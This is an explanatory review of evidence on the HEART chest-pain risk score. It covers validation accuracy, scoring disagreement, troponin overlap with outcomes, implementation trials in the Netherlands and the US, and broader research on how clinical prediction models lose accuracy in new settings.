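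These results are uncertain because only 46 patients had an event. The published confidence interval for troponin and ECG, 0.881 to 0.885, is far too narrow for so few events. A standard approximation gives roughly 0.82 to 0.95. About half the patients were missing data on at least one risk factor, mostly smoking or family history, and the researchers filled in the missing values statistically. This may have made the risk-factor item look less useful than it is. They also tested the two-item model on the same patients they used to fit it. A minor ECG abnormality seemed to cut the odds of an event by 80%, which is a sign of overfitting and which the researchers call perhaps spurious.

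Eke Kurt and colleagues mainly compared HEART's performance during and outside office hours, and found that it worked about equally well, with c statistics of 0.82 and 0.83. Their hospital, in Istanbul, also switched to a high-sensitivity test at some point between 2020 and 2025. Among patients who came outside office hours, the c statistic was 0.85 with the old test and 0.82 with the new one, and the confidence intervals overlapped. With 2,800 patients and 402 events, the study is much larger than the one in Kentucky, but it too comes from a single hospital.

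Eke Kurt and colleagues also report that HEART's published risks were too high for their patients in Istanbul. The published risks they used, 12% for the middle band and 65% for the high band, match the early retrospective study, although they name the prospective Dutch study as their source. The prospective study found rates of 16.6% and 50.1%, and the Istanbul rates were 10.5% and 49.2%. Judged against the prospective figures, HEART was well calibrated in the high band and overestimated risk in the middle band. A difference in how the studies defined the outcome may explain that overestimate, since the Dutch researchers counted any procedure to open an artery within six weeks and the Istanbul researchers left out planned ones.

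A HEART score of 3 can be a poor reason to send someone home when the hospital uses an older test. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk With a HEART Score* (Janese, Byun-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,284 visits to a Louisiana hospital in 2017 and 2018, when the hospital used a less sensitive bedside test. Of the 478 patients who scored 3 or less, 21 (4.4%) had a major adverse cardiac event within 90 days, and all 21 had scored exactly 3. The paper presents 4.4% as the risk at a score of 3, but that figure includes patients who scored lower, so the risk at 3 must be higher. If half of the 478 patients scored 3, it would be about 9%.

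Janese and colleagues suggest discharging only patients with 2 points or fewer. However, they followed patients for longer than most studies did and counted strokes and admissions for heart failure, which HEART's developers did not set out to predict. They also had to reconstruct some scores from doctors' notes.

Low-scoring patients seem to be safer where hospitals use the newer high-sensitivity test. Their event rate was 0.6% in Kentucky, 0.8% in the studies in the 2019 meta-analysis that used this test, and 0.36% in the six American departments that Wang and colleagues studied. But it was 2.1% in Istanbul, where about two-thirds of patients had the newer test. These comparisons are between different hospitals, so the test may not be the only cause.

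Appelman and Doevendans, one of whom worked on the Dutch validation, argue that it hardly matters which troponin test a hospital uses. The Istanbul results support this for ranking patients. The Kentucky study raises the possibility that a hospital with the newer test could drop three of HEART's items and rank patients just as well. A score can therefore remain accurate but become much less necessary because one of its items has improved.

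### Different people give the same patient different scores

HEART's developers left the history item to the doctor's discretion, and doctors and nurses use that discretion differently. *The interobserver agreement of the HEART-score, a multicentre prospective study* (van Meerten, Haan and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores that several people gave each of 307 patients who arrived by ambulance at four Dutch hospitals. Ambulance nurses put 71% of patients in the same risk band as the most senior doctor who saw them. Chance alone would have produced agreement in about 40%, given how often each group used each band. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that is (71 − 40) / (100 − 40), or about 0.51. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

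These disagreements affected how safe the low band was. Experienced researchers, scoring from patient records without knowing the outcomes, put 90 patients in the low band, and one of them (1%) had a MACE. Ambulance nurses put 91 patients there, of whom six (7%) had a MACE, and junior doctors put 52 there, of whom five (10%) did. The numbers are small, and the junior doctors saw only some of the patients. But all three groups' scores used the same troponin results, so the differences came entirely from the other four items, mainly history and risk factors.

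A study by Soares and colleagues found a similar problem. It compared the scores doctors gave during their shifts with scores produced by the methods of earlier validation studies, as REBEL EM's *The Real-World Calculation of the HEART Score* describes. Among 336 patients in Massachusetts, the two agreed on whether a patient was low risk about 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48, according to Emergency Care BC's *heart score underwhelms again*. Agreement was lowest on history, for which Eke Kurt and colleagues give a kappa of 0.14.

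In the Dutch validation, cardiologists read the ECGs and a computer added the points. The c statistic of 0.83 is therefore evidence of how well HEART performs when it is scored carefully, and a junior doctor on a busy night may get worse results from the same five items.

### Troponin in both the score and the outcome

Like TIMI, HEART gives points for raised troponin, which also helps define one of the events the score predicts. In the Dutch study, about 41% of patients with a MACE already met the definition on arrival.

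The overlap can raise the c statistic considerably. Suppose that 40% of events are already present on arrival, and that a score separates those patients from event-free patients with a c statistic of 0.95, but has a c statistic of only 0.75 for later events. The overall c statistic is the average of the two, weighted by the number of events, which is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.83. These inputs are invented, but they show that a score could achieve a result like HEART's even if it were much worse at predicting what happens to patients after they go home.

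Procedures may add to the problem. A doctor who sees a suspicious history and a raised troponin is more likely to order an angiogram. If the angiogram shows a narrowed artery and a cardiologist opens it, that procedure counts as a MACE. The score therefore partly predicts how doctors will respond to the information it contains.

Results for EDACS, a New Zealand score based largely on symptoms, suggest how much troponin can matter. EDACS had the best c statistic in the 2017 American study, 0.94, and the worst in the later international comparison, 0.74. The score gives no points for troponin, but the American researchers added 24 points for any patient with raised troponin, and they were predicting heart attacks. The international researchers used EDACS without troponin and predicted a wider range of events. The patients also differed, so troponin may not account for the whole gap.

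This overlap is less of a flaw if the purpose of HEART is diagnosis. Finding out quickly whether a new patient is having a heart attack is useful, even if the same blood test supplies much of the answer. The overlap is more serious for the decision to discharge, which depends on what will happen to patients whose first tests look normal.

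## Trials of using HEART, 2013 to 2019: whether doctors decided differently

HEART ranks patients about as well as doctors do without it, so a hospital that adopts the score may see little change. Researchers tested this in a trial at nine Dutch hospitals, a small trial in North Carolina and two large American before-and-after studies. None found more harm to patients when doctors used HEART. Its effect on decisions ranged from a doubling of early discharges to a change too small to distinguish from chance.

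### Nine hospitals that switched one at a time

*Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain* (Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues, 2017) reports a *stepped-wedge trial*, in which all sites start with usual practice and switch to the new practice at different times, in random order. Every six weeks between July 2013 and August 2014, another hospital began using HEART, until all nine had switched. The first hospital to switch contributed 39 patients under usual care and 389 under HEART care, while the last contributed 170 under usual care and 29 under HEART care.

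Poldervaart and colleagues explain the choice of design in the trial's protocol. Switching whole hospitals from usual care to HEART care keeps the two kinds of care apart. Every hospital eventually gets to use the score, which encourages hospitals to join, and researchers can compare each hospital with its own past. But HEART care always comes after usual care, so anything else that changes during the year can look like an effect of the score.

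Before the switch, the researchers told doctors not to calculate HEART. Afterwards, doctors calculated it for nearly every patient and received a recommendation based on the total. Methodologists call this directive use, as opposed to assistive use, in which the doctor sees only a predicted risk. The recommendation for patients with 3 points or fewer was to discharge them without further tests. They were not to have even a second troponin test unless the first had been taken too early to be reliable. Doctors could overrule the recommendation, and the researchers asked for their reasons when they did.

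The researchers mainly wanted to show that HEART care was not meaningfully less safe than usual care, which statisticians call *non-inferiority*. They expected 17% of patients under usual care to have a MACE within six weeks and would accept a rate up to 3 percentage points higher with HEART care. They calculated that they needed 6,600 patients at ten hospitals. One large hospital withdrew a week before the start, and obtaining consent took up doctors' time, so they enrolled only 3,648. That was still enough to show non-inferiority, partly because event rates varied less between hospitals than they had assumed.

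Under HEART care, 18.9% of patients had a MACE, compared with 22.2% under usual care. After adjustment for time period and hospital, the rate was 1.3 percentage points lower under HEART care, but the upper confidence limit was 2.1 points higher than usual care. Doctors discharged 34.8% of patients within four hours under HEART care and 30.9% under usual care, but the adjusted difference was only 0.7 points (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 7.0). HEART care cost €197 less per patient (interval €876 less to €450 more).

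The safety result is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. HEART care was meant to speed up the discharge of low-scoring patients, who made up 39% of the HEART group. If a 2.1-point increase in the group's MACE rate fell entirely on them, their own rate would rise by more than 5 points. The MACE rate is also a poor measure of mistakes, because a heart attack counts whether the doctor finds it on the first visit or the patient comes back with it. A mistaken discharge therefore may not add to the total, and could lower it if nobody ever diagnoses the heart attack.

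### Why the raw and adjusted differences diverge

The raw difference in MACE was just over 3 percentage points, more than twice the adjusted difference. Most of the raw difference arose because usual-care patients tended to enter the trial earlier, when MACE was more common, so HEART care would have looked better even if it had no effect. Across all patients, 23.6% had a MACE in the first three of the trial's ten periods, compared with 19.3% in the last three. The first three periods included 59% of usual-care patients but only 9% of HEART-care patients, while the last three included 5% and 49%.

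A rough correction compares the two kinds of care only within the same period. Both were in use in eight of the ten periods. The average of the eight differences, with more weight for periods that had many patients in both groups, is about 1.9 points in HEART's favour. The researchers' model also adjusts for which hospital each patient attended, and gives 1.3 points.

It is not clear why the event rate fell during the year. Later patients were slightly healthier (33% of those under HEART care had a history of cardiovascular disease, compared with 37% under usual care), but adjusting for such differences barely changed the result. Most of the fall was in unstable angina, which doctors diagnosed in 157 patients under usual care and 105 under HEART care. The number with the most common type of heart attack was almost the same, at 214 and 211. Diagnosing unstable angina depends more on a doctor's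 judgement than diagnosing a heart attack does, so a change in how doctors diagnosed it could explain some of the fall.

### How often doctors overrode the score, and why

Doctors departed from the recommendation for 291 of the 715 low-scoring patients, or 41%. (Poldervaart and colleagues give 18% in their discussion, but that is the rate for all patients with a score, including the middle band, where no decision counted as a departure.) Doctors observed 234 of the 291 patients for a long time or admitted them. They ordered a second troponin test for 170 and an exercise test for 52, and some patients had more than one of these.

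Doctors gave no reason for 55% of the 291 patients. They cited intuition for 24%, a more likely alternative diagnosis for 11% and logistics for 9%. The researchers suggest that habits are hard to change and that some doctors worried about the score's safety.

Doctors discharged only 416 of the 715 low-scoring patients within four hours, which limited how much the score could increase early discharges. If they had discharged all 715 that quickly, the early discharge rate under HEART care would have been 51% instead of 35%.

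Of the 291 patients whom doctors kept or tested, 11 (3.8%) had a MACE, compared with three of the 424 (0.7%) for whom doctors followed the recommendation. When only heart attacks, emergency procedures and deaths are counted, the figures were five and none. Doctors may have noticed something that the score left out. But further testing also uncovers disease, and a second troponin test can reveal a heart attack that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, so these figures do not prove that the doctors' instincts were good.

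One of the five was a woman who died of an unknown cause four weeks after her visit. Her doctor had given her 3 points, but she should have had 4 because she was over 65 and had previously had a stroke.

American doctors also seem to distinguish between patients within the low band. *The disutility of stress testing in low-risk HEART Pathway patients* reports that stress testing was uncommon and rarely useful in this group, but that each extra point on the items other than troponin roughly doubled the odds of having the test. Men were also more likely to have it. Doctors override other protocols too. *Adherence to Accelerated Diagnostic Protocol for Chest Pain in Five Emergency Departments* reports that doctors at five Canadian sites very rarely followed a new protocol based on a high-sensitivity troponin test, despite extensive efforts to educate them. Among patients with a low first troponin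 result, those whose care departed from the protocol had worse outcomes. As in the Netherlands, this could be because doctors had reason to worry about those patients.

### The HEART Pathway trial in North Carolina

The HEART Pathway adds a second troponin test, three hours after the first. Patients count as low risk only if they score 3 or less and both tests are negative. Emergency physicians at Wake Forest, an academic medical centre in North Carolina, compared it with usual care in 282 patients between 2012 and 2014. Mahler, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *HEART Pathway Accelerated Diagnostic Protocol Implementation*, summarise the results:

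| Outcome | Usual care (141 patients) | HEART Pathway (141 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Early discharge | 18.4% | 39.7% |
| Stress testing or angiography within 30 days | 68.8% | 56.7% |
| Median hospital stay | 21.9 hours | 9.9 hours |

The 12.1-point difference in testing at day 30 was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). By one year it had shrunk to 8.5 points and was no longer significant, according to *The HEART Pathway Randomized Controlled Trial One-year Outcomes* (2019). Nine patients in the Pathway group and four in the usual-care group were first tested after day 30, so doctors had postponed some tests instead of avoiding them.

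None of the 66 low-risk patients had a MACE within a year. That is reassuring but weak evidence, because a sample this small could show no events even if the true rate were about 5%. An investigator also rescored each patient and alerted the doctor if a low score should have been high, a check that ordinary hospitals don't have.

The trial randomised individual patients, so doctors who had learned to use the Pathway may also have become more willing to discharge patients in the usual-care group, which would have made the measured effect smaller. Doctors kept 19 of the 66 low-risk patients (29%) in hospital against the recommendation.

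### Larger American rollouts

Wake Forest then built the Pathway into its electronic records at three emergency departments. *Safely Identifying Emergency Department Patients With Acute Chest Pain for Early Discharge* (Mahler, Lenoir and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,713 patients from the year before with 4,761 from the year after. The share hospitalized within 30 days fell from 61.6% to 55.6%. Doctors classed 30.7% of patients as low risk, and 0.4% of these had a heart attack or died within 30 days.

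JournalFeed's *HEART Pathway*, a summary of the one-year results, reports that the difference lasted, with 69% of patients admitted before the change and 62% after it. The proportion who died or had a heart attack was similar, at 12.4% before and 11.6% after. Researchers lost track of more than a tenth of the later patients, but the comparison of deaths and heart attacks held under every assumption they made about the missing cases.

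When a doctor ordered a troponin test for someone with chest pain, a window appeared prompting them to use the Pathway. They could decline, but they had to respond. Researchers checked the tool's use every week and emailed doctors who had ignored it. Even so, about 16% of patients had no risk label, presumably because nobody completed the assessment. Doctors classed 30.7% as low risk and, according to Healio (2018), 53.2% as not low risk.

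Part of the Pathway's effect may have been hidden because some doctors in the "before" group were already using it. The year-long "before" period began in November 2013, while the earlier trial was still enrolling patients at the main hospital.

The largest study, *Effect of a HEART Care Pathway on Chest Pain Management* (Sharp, Baecker and colleagues, 2019), analysed 65,393 emergency visits at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, which insures patients and runs hospitals. The share of visits that led to hospital care or a stress test within 30 days fell from 35.5% to 31.8%. The researchers also used an *interrupted time series*, which estimates the trend before a change and tests whether later results depart from it. By this method, the rate was 4.4 percentage points lower after 12 months and still falling. Both before and after the change, 0.6% of patients died or had a heart attack within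 30 days.

### Why the effects differed

The studies measured hospital use in different ways, but the figures suggest how cautious usual care was in each place. All are raw percentages.

| Study | Measure | Usual care | With HEART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch trial | Admitted at first visit | 34% | 31% |
| Wake Forest trial | Admitted or kept in an observation unit at first visit | 78% | 60% |
| Wake Forest rollout | Hospital care within 30 days | 61.6% | 55.6% |
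| Kaiser rollout | Hospital care or stress test within 30 days | 35.5% | 31.8% |

HEART made the most difference where doctors had been keeping the most patients in hospital. Dutch doctors already sent two-thirds of their patients home under usual care, so there was less unnecessary care for the score to remove. Four studies are too few to establish a rule, but the Dutch and Kaiser results were similar, with rates starting at about 35% and falling by just under 4 points in both.

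The fall at Kaiser was statistically significant and the Dutch one was not because Kaiser had 18 times as many patients. The Dutch confidence interval for early discharge extended about 6 percentage points either side of the estimate, and recruiting all 6,600 planned patients would have narrowed that only to about 5. The Dutch trial was designed to test safety and was unlikely to detect a small change in decisions.

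The trials also defined "early discharge" differently. It meant leaving within four hours in the Dutch trial, but in the Wake Forest trial it meant leaving the emergency department without a stress test or angiography, however long that took. At least three-quarters of Wake Forest's low-risk patients stayed for more than five and a half hours, so the Dutch researchers would not have counted their discharge as early.

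The added troponin test may have reassured doctors, since many in the Netherlands ordered one anyway. Doing so departed from the Dutch protocol, so the Dutch override rate of 41% is hard to compare with Wake Forest's 29%. If we count only the low-scoring patients whom doctors admitted or observed for a long time, the Dutch rate was 33%, close to Wake Forest's. The second test therefore seems to explain little of the difference in how willing doctors were to send patients home. According to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, the Pathway has since adopted set questions for the patient's history and also excludes anyone with known coronary disease from the low-risk group.

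Enthusiasm at the hospital probably matters, but it cannot fully explain the difference between the Dutch trial and the American studies. HEART's inventor helped to run the Dutch trial, and its staff trained doctors with practice cases before each hospital switched to HEART. But doctors in the American rollout received prompts for a year, whereas the last Dutch hospital used HEART for less than two months. Kaiser's steadily falling rates suggest that habits take time to change. Doctors may ignore a tool if hospitals put little pressure on them to use it. In a study that combined the Pathway with CT scans of the coronary arteries, doctors completed the electronic form for only 19.7% of eligible patients (*Feasibility and Impact of the Combined Application of Coronary CT Angiography*).

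Study design could explain some of the remaining difference. The Wake Forest trial compared patients treated at the same time, so its large effect cannot be due to a trend over time. The before-and-after studies are more vulnerable to such trends, although both research teams allowed for them in their analyses.

### Safer, different or better?

The evidence that HEART is safe to use is fairly good, and the Kaiser data are the strongest because they cover so many patients. But doctors in these studies were free to ignore the score. In the Dutch trial, 2.0% of all low-scoring patients had a MACE (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 3.3%), and most of those patients had received extra care. Nobody knows how they would have fared if a rule had forced doctors to send them home.

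HEART's effect on doctors' decisions seems to depend on the setting, as the table above suggests. In a Michigan trial, Frisoli, Nowak and colleagues left doctors less choice. Their *Henry Ford HEART Score Randomized Trial* took 105 patients who already had a score of 3 or less and randomised them to early discharge or to stress testing in an observation unit. Early discharge shortened stays and lowered charges. This shows what a hospital could save if its doctors acted on low scores, but not whether they would. The trial was also far too small to detect a rise in rare events.

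There is little evidence that HEART improves health. No study found that it reduced deaths or heart attacks, and its main purpose was to spare low-risk patients unnecessary care. Dutch patients under HEART care reported slightly better quality of life after three months (an average of 0.77 against 0.73, where 1 is full health), but about a third had not completed the questionnaire. In the Wake Forest rollout, doctors diagnosed heart attacks at the first visit in 6.6% of patients, up from 5.7%. Better detection may have helped some of these people, but rates of death and heart attack during follow-up hardly differed.

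### What researchers can learn without a trial

*When impact trials are not feasible* (Janse, Stel and colleagues, 2024) describes several alternatives to trials like the Dutch one, and the HEART studies show what can go wrong with those alternatives.

The simplest study is a *comparison of decisions*. Researchers take existing records, calculate what the score would have recommended and count how often doctors did something else. One British study compared a kidney-failure score with national guidelines for referring patients to a specialist. Among 39,476 patients, using the score would have removed 2,386 referrals and added 3,483. This shows that the score would change care if doctors followed it, but not whether patients would benefit.

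Such estimates also depend heavily on case mix. Before their trial, Mahler and colleagues estimated from the records of 1,070 patients in an observation unit that 82% could go home early under the Pathway. In data from 18 emergency departments, where acute coronary syndromes were far more common, the figure was 20%. Neither estimate shows how much the Pathway would change practice, because doctors would have discharged some of those patients anyway and kept others despite a low score.

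Surveys can partly show whether doctors would take a risk score into account. Researchers asked 60 Dutch kidney specialists whether they would accept a donor kidney in six hypothetical cases, first without a predicted risk and then with one. With the prediction, the specialists agreed with one another more often and felt more certain. But they might decide differently if they were responsible for a real patient.

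A *before-and-after study* observes real decisions, but other things change too, which can make its results misleading. In the Dutch trial, 59.8% of patients under usual care later visited an outpatient clinic, compared with 69.6% under HEART care. After adjustment for time and hospital, the 10-point increase became a decrease of 0.9 points. A simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed hundreds of extra visits to HEART.

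The problem is worse when the periods are far apart. *Implementation of the European Society of Cardiology 0/3-hour accelerated diagnostic protocol* reports that discharges from the emergency department rose from 27.1% to 56.5% under a new troponin protocol. But it compares patients from 2011 with those from 2018, and heart attacks were more common in the earlier group. Veasey, Snavely and colleagues (2024), in *The High‐Sensitivity HEART Pathway Safely Reduces Hospitalizations Regardless of Sex or Race*, studied a version of the Pathway with a newer troponin test. Their "before" period ended in April 2020 and their "after" period began that November, so the covid-19 pandemic could have affected who came to hospital and whom doctors admitted.

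One safeguard is a negative control, a second outcome that the score should not affect but other changes would. If HEART seemed to reduce admissions for chest pain, for instance, researchers could check whether admissions for abdominal pain had also fallen. Another is an interrupted time series like Kaiser's, although it cannot rule out some other change that happened at the same time.

Researchers use *outcome modelling* to estimate whether following the score would be better for patients. They divide past patients into four groups, according to whether the score would have recommended treatment and whether the patient received it, and compare the groups' outcomes. This comparison can mislead because doctors had reasons for their decisions. In the Dutch trial, low-scoring patients had a MACE rate of 3.8% when doctors overrode the recommendation and 0.7% when they followed it. Without correction,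 these rates would imply that extra care made events five times as common. To correct for the doctors' reasons, researchers would need to know what had worried them, but in most cases the doctors gave no reason or cited only intuition. The method also fails if doctors nearly always make the same decision for a certain kind of patient, because no comparable patients receive the other kind of care.

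*Decision curve analysis* starts from how many false alarms a doctor would accept to catch one event. It calculates *net benefit* by subtracting a weighted number of false positives from the number of true positives, then dividing by the number of patients. The weight is the odds at the risk threshold. For a doctor who would keep anyone with a risk of 2% or more, the weight is 2/98, or about 0.02.

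In the Dutch trial, 1,766 patients had a HEART score and 329 of them had a MACE. Keeping only patients who scored 4 or more would have kept 315 with a MACE and 736 without. At a 2% threshold, the net benefit of this rule is (315 − 0.0204 × 736) / 1,766, or 0.170. Keeping everyone gives (329 − 0.0204 × 1,437) / 1,766, which is also 0.170. Keeping everyone has the higher net benefit at a 1% threshold (0.178 against 0.174), and using HEART has the higher net benefit at 3% (0.165 against 0.161).

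This takes only a few minutes with data from an external validation, and it shows that HEART's usefulness depends on how much risk a doctor will tolerate. But it assumes that doctors keep everyone above the cut-off and discharge everyone below it, and that keeping a patient prevents the harm. The Dutch doctors' decisions show how unrealistic the first assumption can be.

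## Reviews of hundreds of scores, 2015 to 2025: how much accuracy is lost in new settings

Many research teams have tested TIMI and HEART, but most clinical scores have been tested outside their derivation cohort only once or not at all. Since 2015, several groups have therefore studied large numbers of scores together to find out how much accuracy they typically lose in new settings and how that affects decisions. Most of this work concerns heart disease. It mainly covers regression models that produce a percentage directly instead of adding up points, but researchers test both kinds of score in the same way.

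### How much discrimination scores lose

*External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015) followed up 127 new models and found external validations of only 32. The AUC fell by a median of 0.05 between the original study and the validation. It fell by at least 0.03 in 19 models and did not rise by that much in any.

A fall of 0.05 matters more for a weak score than for a strong one, because an AUC of 0.5 is already no better than guessing. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, therefore measured the change against the part of the original AUC above 0.5:

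change = (validation AUC − derivation AUC) / (derivation AUC − 0.5) × 100%

GRACE, one of the scores Backus and colleagues compared with HEART, had an AUC of 0.83 when its developers built it and a median of 0.80 in later validations, a change of (0.80 − 0.83) / (0.83 − 0.5), or −9%. CHADS2, which predicts strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, fell from 0.82 to a median of 0.65, a change of −53%. This means it typically lost more than half of its ability to rank patients.

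Wessler and colleagues used a registry at Tufts Medical Center in Boston that lists 1,382 cardiovascular models published between 1990 and 2015. They found 2,030 external validations of these models. The median AUC was 0.77 in derivation and 0.73 in validation, and the median change was −11.1%. Of the 1,147 validations for which both figures were available, 795 (69%) showed a fall. (The paper's abstract gives 81%, apparently because it counts validations with no original AUC for comparison as falls.)

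Clinicians on the team also judged how closely each validation population resembled the original one. They compared where the patients came from, who was eligible, what treatment they received and when, and how long researchers followed them. A population was closely related if the developers had set it aside from the original dataset by date or place. It was related if it came from different data but had no clinically important differences from the original population, and distantly related if it had such differences.

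| Validation population | Validations | Median AUC | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | 0.78 | −3.7% |
| Related | 862 | 0.75 | −9.0% |
| Distantly related | 717 | 0.70 | −17.2% |

Individual results varied widely around these medians. In distantly related populations, a quarter of validations showed a loss of more than 42%, but another quarter showed no loss or an improvement. TIMI's discrimination also improved when researchers moved from drug-trial patients to emergency department patients.

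Two populations with the same disease can still be distantly related. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* (2021), a longer report from the same project, describes a heart-attack model built on a trial in which every patient received clot-dissolving drugs. Its AUC fell by 24% when tested on a later trial in which fewer than half of the patients had received these drugs and some had enrolled only after leaving hospital.

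Relatedness predicted the loss better than the other features that Wessler and colleagues examined, though judging it takes expertise and is partly subjective. After they adjusted for those features, the loss was 9.8 percentage points greater in distantly related populations than in closely related ones (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 18.8). Scores seemed to do better when their developers reported the validation in the original paper, but after adjustment this difference could have been due to chance.

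### Why one good validation says little about the next

CRUSADE is a score for the risk of serious bleeding after certain heart attacks. A Spanish team tested it a year after publication and found an AUC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). The next eight validations gave AUCs between 0.51 and 0.81, and the pooled estimate from all nine was 0.69. A hospital elsewhere could therefore not have counted on even the 0.77 at the bottom of the Spanish team's interval.

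The confidence interval described only the uncertainty about the AUC in patients like those in the Spanish study. A hospital elsewhere also needs to know how much the AUC varies from one population to another. van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, estimated this from 1,603 validations of 469 models in the Tufts registry. A model's true AUC had a standard deviation of about 0.055 between settings. The 95% range for a new setting is

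average AUC ± 1.96 × √(s² + τ²)

where s is the standard error of the average and τ is the standard deviation between settings. More validations shrink s towards zero, but they do not shrink τ. If τ is 0.05, the range is at least 0.1 on either side of the average, however many validations there have been. A score with an average AUC of 0.75 could therefore have an AUC of 0.65 or 0.85 at the next hospital.

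About half of the 469 models had only one validation, which is not enough to estimate τ. Standard methods then set τ to zero and produce ranges that are much too narrow. van Leeuwen and colleagues instead use a value of τ from the other models. They also move each estimate towards the average for all models, about 0.73, because an unusually high first result is likely to be partly luck. Applying their figures to the first CRUSADE validation gives a forecast of about 0.78 for the next setting, with a range of roughly 0.64 to 0.92. Three of the next eight results were below that range, because CRUSADE's performance varied more than that of most models.

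These findings support Van Calster and colleagues' description of a single validation as a "snapshot". But some of the variation comes from differences in case mix and does not mean that a score has failed. Van Leeuwen and colleagues could not separate out this effect because they lacked data on individual patients.

### Retesting 104 models on data from clinical trials

In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) used data on individual patients from 17 clinical trials to test models from the Tufts registry. They could test only 104 of the 674 candidate models, mostly because the trials had not recorded all the information the others needed. Some models matched more than one trial, so the team ran 158 validations.

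The median AUC fell from 0.76 in derivation to 0.64 in validation, and the median loss on Wessler and colleagues' scale was 49%. Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of this loss to the trials' narrower case mix. They estimated that share by calculating the AUC each model would have had in the trial if all its predictions had been correct, and the median was 0.68. The rest of the loss came from predictions that were wrong for the new patients. Relative to the calculated AUC, this part of the loss was 11% in related populations and 33% in distantly related ones.

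Models for acute coronary syndromes, the ones most similar to TIMI and HEART, did better. Their median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and differences in case mix alone were expected to lower it to 0.71, so they explained nearly all of the fall. Models for chronic heart failure lost 55% of their discrimination, and case mix explained only part of the loss.

The overall loss of 49% is much larger than the 11% in published validations of models from the same registry. One reason is the trials' narrower case mix. Another is that distantly related populations made up 64% of Gulati and colleagues' validations but only 42% of the published ones. Researchers may also be more likely to run and publish validations of models that look promising. The 11% figure is probably a better guide for an ordinary hospital with varied patients, although it may be somewhat optimistic.

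Wessler and colleagues had found no external information on calibration for 86% of the models in the registry. Gulati and colleagues used the trial data to test calibration and found a median error of about half the event rate. Where 10% of patients have an event, for example, the predicted risks would be wrong by about 5 percentage points on average. The error was about as large in related populations as in distantly related ones, so a hospital cannot assume that a score's percentages are right just because its patients resemble those in the derivation cohort.

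### Overfitting and different event rates

Overfitting, in which chance patterns shape a score, can begin when developers choose the variables. If they test 40 variables unrelated to the outcome and keep those with a p-value below 0.05, they will keep two on average. Variables that do matter can also look more important than they are, especially when the derivation cohort has few events.

An overfitted score ranks new patients less well, and its predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Researchers measure this with the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when the predictions are spread out by the right amount and below 1 when they are too extreme. The median slope in Gulati and colleagues' validations was 0.64. A slope below 1 can result from overfitting, but also from predictors that really matter less in the new population.

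*Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* gives better evidence that poor methods cause some of the loss. The researchers checked 556 models for six faults in how developers had built them, including too few events for the number of variables, poor handling of missing data and failure to correct for overfitting. They rated the 95% of models with at least one fault as being at high risk of bias. These models had a median loss of discrimination of 12%, compared with 0.9% for models at low risk. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was 17 percentage points (interval 6.6 to 28). The size of the gap is uncertain because only 20 models were at low risk, but the result suggests that developers could avoid much of the loss by using better methods.

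The researchers thought some of these faults would do little harm if the derivation cohort had at least 25 events for each variable the developers considered. TIMI's developers had about 327 events and 12 candidate variables, or about 27 events per variable. This may be one reason the score lost little accuracy in the ESSENCE trial.

A difference in event rates mainly harms calibration. Suppose a hospital has twice the event rate of the derivation cohort. If this is because its patients are older, and the score includes age, the predicted risks will also be higher and may still be correct. But if the hospital has worse treatments or counts more kinds of event, the score doesn't account for that, and the predicted risks will be too low.

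Scores also often overestimate risk. American guidelines recommend statins for people whose ten-year cardiovascular risk is at least 7.5% according to a model called the pooled cohort equations. Researchers later found that the equations overestimated risk in several populations, which could lead doctors to treat many people unnecessarily.

Differences in event rate seem to affect discrimination much less. In about half of the validations that Wessler and colleagues could compare, the event rate differed from the original by more than 40%. After adjustment, discrimination fell by only 1.5 percentage points more in these validations than in the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

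### When using a score is worse than ignoring it

Net benefit can show whether errors like these matter for a decision. In symbols,

net benefit = (TP − FP × t / (1 − t)) / N

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, t is the risk threshold and N is the number of patients. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

The invented hospital has 1,000 chest-pain patients, 100 of whom have an event. Its score predicts risks of 2%, 20% and 80% in the three bands, twice the true risk in each. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, they will treat the 500 patients in the middle and high bands, of whom 95 have an event and 405 do not. At this threshold, each false positive counts 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, times as much as a true positive. The net benefit is (95 − 405 × 0.25) / 1,000, or −0.006, so the hospital would do slightly better to treat nobody.

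If the hospital halves the predictions, only the high band is above the threshold. Doctors then treat 60 patients who have an event and 90 who do not, and the net benefit is (60 − 90 × 0.25) / 1,000, or 0.038. The score ranks patients as before, but using it is now better than treating nobody.

Gulati and colleagues calculated net benefit for 132 of their validations. They called a model harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of treating everyone or treating nobody, whichever was better. 8% of models were harmful at a threshold equal to the event rate, 55% at half the event rate and 44% at twice the event rate. 91% were harmful at some threshold from half to twice the event rate.

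Models did well at thresholds equal to the event rate partly because the alternatives are weakest there. If 10% of 1,000 patients have an event and the threshold is 10%, treating everyone has a net benefit of (100 − 900 × 0.1 / 0.9) / 1,000, which is zero, so a model only has to do better than zero. When the threshold is half the event rate, treating everyone is a fairly good policy, and a model with badly calibrated predictions can easily do worse.

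This is a problem for any score that doctors use to decide which patients with chest pain can go home. Doctors want to discharge patients whose risk is below 1% or 2%, but the average risk in an emergency department may be 10% or 20%. At a threshold of 1% in the Dutch trial, keeping every patient had a higher net benefit than following HEART, so HEART would count as harmful there.

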